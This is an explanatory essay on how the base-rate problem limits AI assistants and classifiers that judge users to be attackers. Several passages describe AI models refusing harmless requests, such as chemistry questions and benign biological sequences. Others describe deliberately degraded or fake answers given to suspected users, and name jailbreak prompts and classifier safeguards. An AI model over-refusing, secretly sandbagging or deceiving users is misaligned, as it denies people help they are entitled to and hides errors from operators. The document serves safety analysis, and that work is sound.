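# Base rates and false alarms when AI models judge users to be attackers

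## The base-rate problem and what it means to deceive a user by mistake

The base-rate problem is that when a test looks for something rare, most of its positive results can be wrong even if the test rarely errs. Doctors face this problem when they screen for uncommon diseases, and computer-security researchers have known since the late 1990s that it limits programs that detect break-ins. It also affects AI chat assistants. Companies want their language models to withhold help from people who would use it to do harm, but a model often has only the conversation to judge by.

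A user who asks an assistant how a piece of malware hides from antivirus software could be an attacker who wants to copy the trick, an analyst whose employer has just found the program on its network, or a curious reader who saw it in the news. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models mentions a similar case, in which a penetration tester (someone hired to break into a system to find its weaknesses) asks about existing malware. Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, so Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing a reply that suits the whole group. That choice depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 are attackers and, if the model tries to treat attackers differently, on how well it can tell them apart from the rest.

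### Four measures and one rule

The base rate is the share of all users, conversations or messages that are actually hostile. A flag is a judgment, by the model itself or by a separate classifier, that a user or request is hostile. Sensitivity is the share of real attackers the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent users it flags. Engineers can estimate both in a laboratory by running the system on known attacks and known innocent examples.

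Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Anyone who has to act on a flag needs this number, and the laboratory alone cannot supply it, because it also depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule makes the connection. In words: divide the correct flags by all the flags, correct and mistaken together. As a formula:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

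Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the base-rate problem with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick, and the test detects 99 of them. It also gives false alarms for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999 people. Of the 10,098 positive results, 99 are correct, which is just under 1%. People who hear that a test is "99% accurate" rarely guess so low, and Axelsson admits that the result surprised him too. Psychologists and statisticians call this neglect of the base rate the base-rate fallacy.

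### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson studied intrusion detection, in which software reads a computer system's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. He published a revised version of the argument in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, with the same central figures. Both versions use the example of a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its logs grow by about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each recording one action. Axelsson assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day and used two in the calculation. He estimated from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in logs that each would appear in about ten records. That gives 20 intrusive records in 1,000,000, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

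Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000. The formula gives 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), which is 0.667. Axelsson prints this as 66%. (The 1999 version has "0.66%", a misprint, since he describes the figure as about two thirds in the same sentence.) He groups the records in tens, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The detector catches both and raises one false alarm among the other 99,998, so two alarms in three are real. If sensitivity is a more realistic 70%, the detector catches an average of 1.4 intrusions a day and still raises one false alarm, so precision drops to 58%.

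A detector that catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 innocent events is therefore wrong in a third of its alarms. If the installation has only one intrusion a day, the low end of the range Axelsson assumes, half of the alarms are false.

Losing 30 points of sensitivity lowered precision by only about eight points. A worse false-positive rate lowers it far more. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be very good for most tests, the installation gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He wanted designers to judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, since a rate that looks tiny relative to the number of innocent events can still produce far more false alarms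 than real ones.

He then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be correct. A few came close to meeting the requirement. He doubted how well those results would hold in real use, partly because he suspected that the testers in one large evaluation had varied the attacks but kept the innocent background traffic much the same.

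Two decades later the problem had hardly eased. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimated that even the best false-alarm rates had improved only tenfold since Axelsson wrote, while the volume of data had grown by more. In his example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which produces about 440,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could handle 12 alarms an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Counting each packet separately inflates the total, as Erbacher partly concedes when he calls data grouped into sessions less problematic, but the number of analysts needed would still be large after a substantial correction.

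Two of Axelsson's warnings about terms matter to anyone who reviews a detector. First, accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is nearly useless when attacks are rare. In Axelsson's installation, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate. Second, researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of alarms that are false and even the share of attacks that a system misses. In Axelsson's first example, the same detector has a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but 33% of its alarms are false. Axelsson himself defines the false alarm rate as the false-positive rate, then writes of a 50% false alarm rate when he means that half of the alarms are false.

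### From audit records to conversations

Bayes' rule applies to conversations as it does to log files, but the numbers that go into it do not carry over. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them, so his 2 in 100,000 is not an estimate of how many people attack a chat assistant. Chat assistants plausibly do have many more innocent users than attackers, and even a moderate imbalance lowers a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) presents a detector for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and reports a precision of 81.5% on a test set in which 588 of 10,654 conversations were attacks. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, precision would be about 7% if one conversation in a thousand were an attack.

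Axelsson's unit of analysis also needs rethinking. He set it at ten audit records and admitted that he had avoided the question of which unit to use. A chat service can count messages, conversations or accounts. Even if the false-positive rate per conversation is low, a user's chance of being falsely flagged grows over a year of conversations. If a system flags 1 innocent conversation in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a person who holds 200 innocent conversations has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

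The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. An analyst who asks about malware every working day will keep triggering the same mistake, while someone who wants recipes may never trigger it. Limited evidence from the neighbouring field of scam detection is consistent with this. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.7% on ordinary dialogue and 6.6% on innocent conversations written to resemble the opening of a scam. The second figure is based on 5 errors in 76 conversations, with a confidence interval from 2.8% to 14.5%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A single false-positive rate for "innocent users" is probably an average over people whose individual rates differ widely.

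A detector reads an audit record that is already complete, but a model can ask questions before it decides, and the user can explain the request. The analyst can mention, for example, that the malware came off a colleague's laptop. Such explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because an attacker can type them too. Anthropic's position is that unverified reasons can still make a malicious reading more or less likely, though people will sometimes invent them to jailbreak the model, that is, to talk it out of its safety rules. Attackers also rephrase their requests, so a sensitivity measured on known attacks may not last. The detectors in Axelsson's survey did much worse on attacks that were new to them.

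Axelsson also assumed that the alarms would go to one security officer, who probably had other duties. He had no experiments on how such officers behave, but he inferred from research on power stations, paper mills and ships that most people would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. When the officer loses faith, the people in charge learn that the detector is failing. When a chat model acts on its own flags, no officer sees them. Its precision can be 2% for months, and only the innocent users it has flagged are in a position to notice. Whether they do depends on what the model does to them.

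### What a wrongly flagged user can find out

If the model wrongly flags the analyst, its simplest response is to refuse. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, lists certain categories of harmful instruction that call for refusal or "safe completion", an answer that stays within safe limits. A refused analyst loses time and may get angry, but he knows that he hasn't been given an answer, and he can explain himself, complain or look elsewhere.

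Claude can refuse a request without judging whether the user is malicious. Anthropic argues that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, and that Claude can decline a usually harmless request while acknowledging that the user is probably not malicious. Low precision is no objection to such a refusal, because Claude has not accused the user of anything. Any objection would be that innocent people go without help they needed.

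In an open downgrade, the flagged user is told that he is getting a weaker model or a limited answer, so the analyst knows to check the rest. With hidden degradation, he gets a deliberately worse answer and believes it is a normal one. Anthropic calls this "deceptively sandbagging" and asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is not helping, though Claude doesn't have to say why.

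Active deception goes further and supplies false answers. Defenders have a reason to use it, because an honest refusal shows an attacker which wording failed. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces refusals with harmless fakes that look like successful jailbreaks, so that an automated attack stops searching. The system acts whenever the underlying model refuses, so an innocent user refused by mistake can get a fake answer instead. Under Anthropic's constitution, however, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with.

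The difference is practical for the analyst. Suppose the model makes up a method that the malware uses to hide. The analyst searches his employer's machines for traces of that method, finds none, and reports that the network is clean. He has no reason to appeal because he thinks the model helped him. Hidden degradation can do the same damage by leaving out the one detail he needed.

Deceiving users also misleads the operator. Wrongful refusals produce complaints, which are at least rough evidence about the false-positive rate, but a convincing deception produces very few. The operator could take the small number of complaints as a sign of high precision, even though at Axelsson's 58% precision about 42 of every 100 deceived users would be innocent, and at his 2%, 98 would be.

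### Why honeypots mostly escape the problem

Security engineers have nevertheless deceived intruders for decades, mostly without running into the base-rate problem. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll created realistic files about a fictional government project, and the intruder he was tracking spent long enough on them for Stoll to trace the connection. This kind of decoy is now called a honeypot. It is a server, account or file that no legitimate user has any reason to touch.

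In terms of Bayes' rule, contact with the decoy is the flag, and its false-positive rate is tiny because innocent people almost never go there. Suppose, for illustration, that Axelsson's installation had a decoy server, that half of the intruders found it, and that one employee a month wandered in by accident. Over 30 days, the decoy would flag 30 intruders and one employee, a precision of 97%. The base rate is still 2 in 100,000, but the flag now relies on evidence that innocent behaviour rarely produces.

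The one employee also suffers little harm. He had no work to do on the decoy, so its false files are unlikely to end up in anything he relies on, and the real servers still work normally for him. His visit leaves a record, so a colleague can ask him about it.

Everyone who enters the decoy is an operator-designated adversary, which means the operators have marked them as hostile in advance, by a rule they can write down and check. The user who asks about malware is at most a model-inferred adversary, someone the model judges hostile from the conversation alone. He reached the assistant the same way as everyone else and asked a question that innocent people also ask. If the assistant deceives him, it does so within the service he relies on for true answers.

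*Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a "knowledge honeypot" against people who try to copy a language model by querying it. The system has no separate decoy to identify them. It combines signals from a user's queries, such as keywords and length, into a suspicion score and triggers the trap when the score reaches 0.6. Although it is called a honeypot, its adversaries are model-inferred, so it needs a low false-positive rate like any other detector. In simulations with several kinds of heavy but innocent user, it had no false triggers at that threshold, but the margin was thin. The most demanding profile, which asked rapid questions about definitions like someone preparing for an exam, had a 95th-percentile score of 0.57. With the threshold at 0.5, 1.3% of simulated innocent sessions triggered the trap. Real students may also score higher than simulated ones, because they may ask longer questions,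 or more of them, than the simulation allowed for.

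## Estimating how rare attackers are

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a base rate for its chat services. Both publish counts of bans, reports or disrupted operations, and researchers have collected a few million real conversations. An operator can make a rough estimate from this material, but must first decide who counts as an attacker and what to count.

### Who counts as an attacker

On the narrowest definition, an attacker is someone who intends a crime or other serious harm. A definition based on the terms of service is much wider and includes people who use a model to write erotica when the terms forbid it, and people who sign up from a country the company doesn't serve. A definition based on jailbreaking, which means trying to get around a model's restrictions, adds users who test the model's limits out of curiosity. *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of real prompts to the open chatbot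 Vicuna, includes among its examples of jailbreaking a user who wants the model to be Stephen King and swear freely, though few people would call that user an attacker.

The definition of an attacker should match the model's response to attackers. If a rule lets a model give false answers to people who write malware, the relevant base rate is the share of users who write malware to attack someone. If the operator also counts everyone who asked for erotica, the base rate rises and precision appears to improve, but the model is no better at telling malware authors from analysts.

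Even criminal intent doesn't always separate attackers from legitimate users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies and who claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, this person was a legitimate security researcher in some conversations and an extortionist in others.

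### Messages, conversations or accounts

Counting prompts instead of users also changes the estimate, because hostile users are often heavy users. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, lists the seven jailbreak prompts that appeared most often. One called "Narotica" appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, about 18 times each. "Do Anything Now" appeared less often, 2,337 times, but came from 531 users, two and a half times as many.

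Accounts are the natural unit for a ban, but an account isn't always one person. Anthropic's September report describes attackers who stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of hostile accounts would list the company whose key was stolen as the attacker. One account can also cover many people. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity from a business customer that doesn't label its individual users, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, so one employee's activity can lose every colleague their access.

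The conversation is usually the best unit to count when a model judges people from what they type. An operator who wants to know how many people a rule will affect needs a separate count of accounts.

### What the companies publish

The most detailed public study of attackers on a chat service is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network after breaking in.

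The study was meant to describe what attackers do, not to show how many there are. Guru and colleagues say the 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail to match the activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They report that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, so the rise is hard to read as a trend among attackers.

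Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, scams and attempts to copy its models. The company writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Cases chosen this way can prove that serious attackers use Claude, but the number of cases can't be used to estimate how many such attackers there are.

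Anthropic's totals for banned accounts are far larger. It reported 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026, and 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). For the previous half-year, it reported 1.45 million bans, and 1,700 of 52,000 appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). It reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

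These totals include every kind of breach. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a help page for users, lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. The totals aren't broken down by reason, so a student who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who wrote ransomware. The nearly eightfold jump in early 2026 could mean more attackers, but it could equally come from growth in users, stricter detection or a drive against mass sign-ups from unsupported regions.

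Anthropic banned about 2.14 million accounts in 2025, which overlaps most of the study period, so the sample of 832 includes roughly one in every 2,600 banned accounts. That ratio reflects how seldom investigators document a case in detail. The share of banned accounts that belonged to cyber attackers could be many times higher.

OpenAI publishes no comparable total. Its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 gives the number of government requests for data and the number of reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material (126,597), but not the number of accounts banned. OpenAI's threat reports count networks instead, and a network can be a handful of accounts or a great many. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024.

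OpenAI's European figures use yet another unit, the action. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, removing one item and closing its owner's account counts as two actions, and suspensions include warnings. A reader who took the suspensions for banned attackers would be including people who only got a warning.

### Why bans divided by users is not a base rate

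Anthropic's ban totals lack the obvious denominator, the number of accounts active in the same six months. Another company's user count can't replace it, because it covers different users. For example, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the European Union for the six months to September 2026. Dividing Anthropic's 11.4 million bans by that figure gives 6%, but this is not a meaningful base rate.

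The two numbers come from different companies and cover different regions. Anthropic's is a count of bans over half a year, including accounts that may have lasted a few minutes, while OpenAI's is a monthly average of active users of a single feature. OpenAI warns against using its figure for anything except legal compliance. Anthropic's user total isn't public, and even if it were, it would give only the share of accounts that Anthropic bans.

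That share could be lower than the real share of attackers, because companies miss some. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation only after a lead from WhatsApp. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages, so each company may see only a harmless-looking piece of an operation. Adding the companies' counts together would also count some attackers twice.

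The share could also be too high, because some banned users did nothing wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which was 0.4% of all bans and about 11% of those appealed. The real proportion of mistaken bans may lie between those figures. Some innocent users never appeal, which makes 0.4% too low, but innocent users probably appeal more often than guilty ones, which makes 11% too high for all bans. Reviewers also wrongly uphold some bans and wrongly reverse others. A ban can also be correct under the terms of service even if the user isn't an attacker by any narrower definition.

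### What real chat logs show

Chat logs avoid one weakness of ban figures because researchers can examine every conversation, not only those that led to a ban. *WildChat*, the most informative published collection, collected conversations from a free ChatGPT page that required no account. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic, and OpenAI's Moderation classifier flagged 6.05%.

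The tools often disagreed. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, and Moderation did not flag more than half of the messages that Detoxify flagged. The researchers checked examples that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them to be truly toxic. Each tool therefore missed many toxic messages, and a count based on either alone would have been too low.

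However, toxic messages are often not hostile. The Moderation tool classified 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual. The rest made up about 0.7% of all user messages, and they must include insults and violent fiction as well as threats. Both classifiers could also miss a politely worded request for a phishing email, because neither was built to detect fraud.

*WildChat* also counts uses of seven prominent jailbreak prompts. They appeared 9,845 times in all, so they featured in at most about 1% of the conversations. Users mostly copied them from the internet, and several have names that refer to sexual content, such as "EroticaChan" and "NsfwGPT". The count leaves out jailbreaks that users wrote themselves. These findings suggest that attempts to get round the rules are fairly common on an open service and that many of them are meant to produce sexual content.

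The measured rate of toxic content depends at least as much on the service as on the classifier. Using the same Moderation tool, the *WildChat* paper found toxic content in 3.08% of user messages in a sample from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million conversations with many models. The rate was 0.53% in Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. The rate in *WildChat* was almost forty times that in ShareGPT. *WildChat* is probably near the top of the range for general chat services, since the paper acknowledges that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss topics they would avoid elsewhere.

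A larger collection doesn't solve this. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pools more than two million conversations from several sources to study how complex jailbreaks are. Any share computed from such a pool depends on how much each source contributes.

Researchers can also go wrong by counting bad replies instead of bad requests, because the number of bad replies depends partly on the model. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* found that open models without safety measures produced flagged content more often than commercial ones did. In *WildChat*, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which the paper attributes mainly to an OpenAI update.

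*WildChat* and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* also date from the early years of chat assistants. Of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, 80% had misused Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. Chat logs from 2023 contain nothing comparable to that kind of work.

### Correcting a flag rate for errors

An operator knows what share of conversations its detector flags. This flag rate differs from the base rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medicine, where health officials must estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

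The correction starts from the two sources of flags:

flag rate = (base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The base rate of attacks is then (0.005 − 0.004) ÷ (0.8 − 0.004), or about 0.13%. A million conversations would include roughly 1,260 attacks. The detector would catch about 1,000 of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms, for a total of 5,000 flags.

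If the false-positive rate is 0.5% instead, the estimate is zero, because false alarms account for every flag. At 0.6%, the estimate is negative. A base rate can't be negative, so this suggests that the false-positive rate measured in the laboratory is higher than the rate in the live service, or that chance has distorted one of the measurements.

Errors in sensitivity change the estimate far less than errors in the false-positive rate. If the detector catches only 40% of attacks, half as many as the operator believed, the estimated base rate in the first example roughly doubles to 0.25%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate reduced that estimate to zero.

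The correction requires a precise measurement of the false-positive rate. Suppose the operator tested 10,000 conversations known to be innocent and found 40 false flags. The measured rate is 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%, so the estimated base rate could be anything from zero to about 0.26%. With 100,000 innocent conversations and 400 false flags, the range for the base rate narrows to roughly 0.08% to 0.17%. The innocent conversations also have to resemble the service's real traffic.

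Outsiders can't apply the correction to OpenAI's published figures because they can't derive a false-positive rate from them. In the section on accuracy and possible error in its European report for 2024, OpenAI describes how it trains and checks its human reviewers and gives a 42% improvement in a summary score for its Moderation tool.

The operator can check the result by having people read a random sample of conversations, but this is slow when attacks are rare. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find no attacks, the base rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately is more efficient, because most of the attacks that reviewers can find are in the flagged group. Missed attacks are still hard to measure. In the first example, they make up only 0.025% of all conversations, and finding no attacks in 5,000 unflagged conversations would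 rule out only rates above 0.06%.

### Plausible ranges

The ranges below estimate the share of conversations in which the user intends a crime or serious harm to others. The evidence supports them only to within about a factor of ten.

For a consumer chatbot, an attacker rate of 0.01% to 0.1% is plausible. In *WildChat*, 0.7% of messages are toxic but not sexual, and most of these are probably not preparations for a crime. They also come from an anonymous service, and a mainstream service that requires an account should have fewer. The lower end of the range is a guess, and the upper end could be too low if many fraudsters write requests that look ordinary. Jailbreak attempts are probably more common, perhaps 0.1% to 1%, and breaches of the terms of service can reach several per cent where users want sexual content.

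A coding tool probably has a higher rate, perhaps 0.03% to 0.3%. Developing malware was the most common activity among Anthropic's 832 accounts, and most of those accounts used Claude Code. But the study doesn't report what share of innocent customers use Claude Code, and coding sessions may leave more of the detail that got an account into the sample. The threefold increase over a consumer chatbot is therefore a judgment. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers expects its safeguards to reroute a "very small portion" of traffic to another model, and Anthropic has said that the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 affect 0.03% of traffic. Both statements describe how much traffic a safeguard affects, including traffic from innocent users.

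The proportion of attackers is hardest to estimate for a specialised security product, so the range has to be wide, from 0.1% to 5%. Attackers have good reason to want such a product, but its sellers also have good reason to screen buyers. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber and requires customers of GPT-6 Cyber to list the network addresses they will use, while Anthropic sends riskier security work through a verification programme. A product with checks like these probably belongs near the bottom of the range, though someone with a stolen key or a bounty hunter who also commits extortion could get past them. A product that anybody can buy may belong near the top. No published study of the users of such products supports either end of the range.

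Anyone setting a rule should work out its effects at both the low and high estimates of how common attackers are, because the flag rate is little help in telling which estimate is right. On a consumer chatbot, a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 0.4% false-positive rate would flag 0.41% of conversations at the low estimate and 0.48% if attackers were ten times as common.

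## Measuring how often a model misreads a user

A rule that treats attackers differently requires knowing how often a model mistakes innocent users for attackers. Most published false-positive rates are for classifiers that detect dangerous content, but a person can ask for dangerous content without being an attacker. A model judging the person has only a few cues, and innocent users produce all of them too.

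### The cues in a conversation

The easiest cue to detect is the topic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that react to topics. Its system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of frontier AI (Anthropic, 2026). But people who defend against malware have to discuss it as much as people who write it do.

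Vocabulary has the same weakness. Attackers use words like "payload" and "persistence", but these words also appear in any textbook on malware. Even stock jailbreak phrases appear in innocent requests. Zhao and colleagues, who built the system of fake jailbreak answers, also built an analyser that infers the user's intent from the whole conversation. In its instructions, they warn that malicious and benign requests may both contain the patterns attackers commonly use.

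A stated purpose should help more. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, pairs the same question with a harmless motive and a harmful one. For example, someone who asks how to make fire without matches may be preparing for a camping trip or may want to be able to destroy evidence of a crime. A model given only the question can't tell which. But many people don't say why they are asking. Zhao and colleagues tell their analyser to look for users who leave a malicious purpose unstated or fake a benign one, so an innocent user may still be suspected, with or without a good explanation.

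A series of requests can reveal a plan that no single message would. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, in a simulated conversation in which the user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. Anthropic reports that the model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already assembled. But people also ask more specific questions as they learn. An analyst may ask what a piece of malware does, then how it hides, then how to reproduce that technique on a test machine. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5 sometimes gave more technical detail than an opening question needed, and a user who follows up on those details may appear to be escalating.

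Users also claim authority, for example by saying they have permission to test a company's network. Real testers say this, but attackers can too, as with any explanation the model can't check.

These cues often occur together in innocent users. The analyst's job explains his topic, his vocabulary and his increasingly specific questions, so a model that counts them as three separate reasons for suspicion will be far too confident that he is an attacker.

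### Experiments on judging honesty and intent

Lie detection is the closest well-studied task to judging whether what a user says about himself is true. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether people were lying. The studies varied the type and length of the recordings, the proportion of liars, and the persona given to the model.

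When people denied cheating in a game, the model judged more than three-quarters of them to be liars. Cohen's news article about the research, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, reports that in one short interrogation scenario the model was 85.8% accurate on lies and 19.5% accurate on truths. The model therefore called 80.5% of the honest people liars, almost as large a share as of the dishonest ones, so its sensitivity alone would make it look like a much better lie detector than it was.

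Markowitz and Levine also used interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. The model's accuracy on longer interviews was about 42.7%, according to Cohen, and it fell to 15.9% when lies were as rare as in ordinary life. Most of the interviewees in that condition were honest, so most of the errors must have been false accusations.

The bias reversed when people talked about their feelings towards friends. The model judged 71.7% of those statements truthful and reached its best accuracy, 57.7%. Cohen reports that telling the model to act as a federal investigator or a student changed how often it judged statements to be lies, but did not meaningfully improve its accuracy.

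Other language models have been too ready to judge statements true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2023) found that AI models judged 67% to 99% of statements to be true, compared with 59% to 64% for human judges. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), models trained to reason at length judged statements true less often than other models but still more often than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did well on true statements and poorly on lies.

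The same model can therefore accuse most honest people in one setting and believe most speakers in another, so the interrogation result doesn't show that language models are suspicious in general. If an operator instructs a model to watch for attackers, it may judge users more as it judged people in the interrogation setting. This is uncertain, because Markowitz and Levine used recordings of people rather than typed requests to an assistant, and newer models may behave differently. To find out, the operator would have to test the model with the exact instructions it will run under.

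Studies meant to measure malicious intent often measure content instead. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025), the researchers asked GPT-4 to write its own prompt for detecting malicious intent. The prompt is mostly a list of forbidden subjects, such as explicit sexual content, weapons, malware and drug manufacturing, and contains little about what the user wants to do with the answer. A high score with that prompt would show that GPT-4 recognises those subjects.

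Models from the same company differ widely even when they judge content alone, so a false-positive rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another's. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, so its false-positive rate was less than a fifth of Sonnet's, while its sensitivity was about six percentage points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not refuse any of the sequences.

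### Whether models use the base rate

An operator could try to fix the problem by telling the model how rare attackers are, but the direct evidence on whether models use such a number is old. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites research in which both people and language models did better with natural frequencies (counts such as "2 users in 10,000") than with percentages.

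In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery. Across 420 sessions with each model, the second estimates came close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's other estimates.

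However, this was an easy case for Bayes' rule. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If nurses never perform surgery, the person who did must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. Evidence about a suspected attacker is almost never that decisive. The models also supplied their own starting probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would use one that an operator gave them.

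The order of the questions affected the answers too. When Claude first estimated how many doctors and nurses operate, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When that question came last, the median was 95%. This difference is harmless in a hospital puzzle, but it would determine what happens to a user under a rule that acts on anyone rated above 97%.

### What companies have published

The best-documented safeguards on a large chat service are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system refused 0.38% of requests from real users. In the successor, a probe that uses little compute reads the chat model's internal activity during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more.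 Anthropic ran this new system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 1 in 2,000.

Both 0.38% and 0.05% are flag rates, so they include correct flags. They still limit how high the false-positive rate can be, because if the system had flagged much more than 0.05% of innocent queries, the total flag rate would have exceeded 0.05%. The more flags were correct, the further the false-positive rate is below that limit.

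Part of the improvement comes from where the engineers set the threshold for a flag. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, tuned to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in *WildChat*. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new design's 0.05% is a modest reduction. The new design also needs much less compute and withstood attacks better.

An average over all traffic also understates how often classifiers wrongly flag chemists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the original system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and 26.05% on the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. The GPQA rate is nearly 70 times the flag rate on general traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so newer systems may do better.

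The Fable 5 system card reports how often the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, using prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API, the interface for developers, with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model). On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, it refused 0.49%, about 50 times as many. The error rate therefore depends on the whole product, including the system prompt, and an operator who changes that prompt has to measure the rate again.

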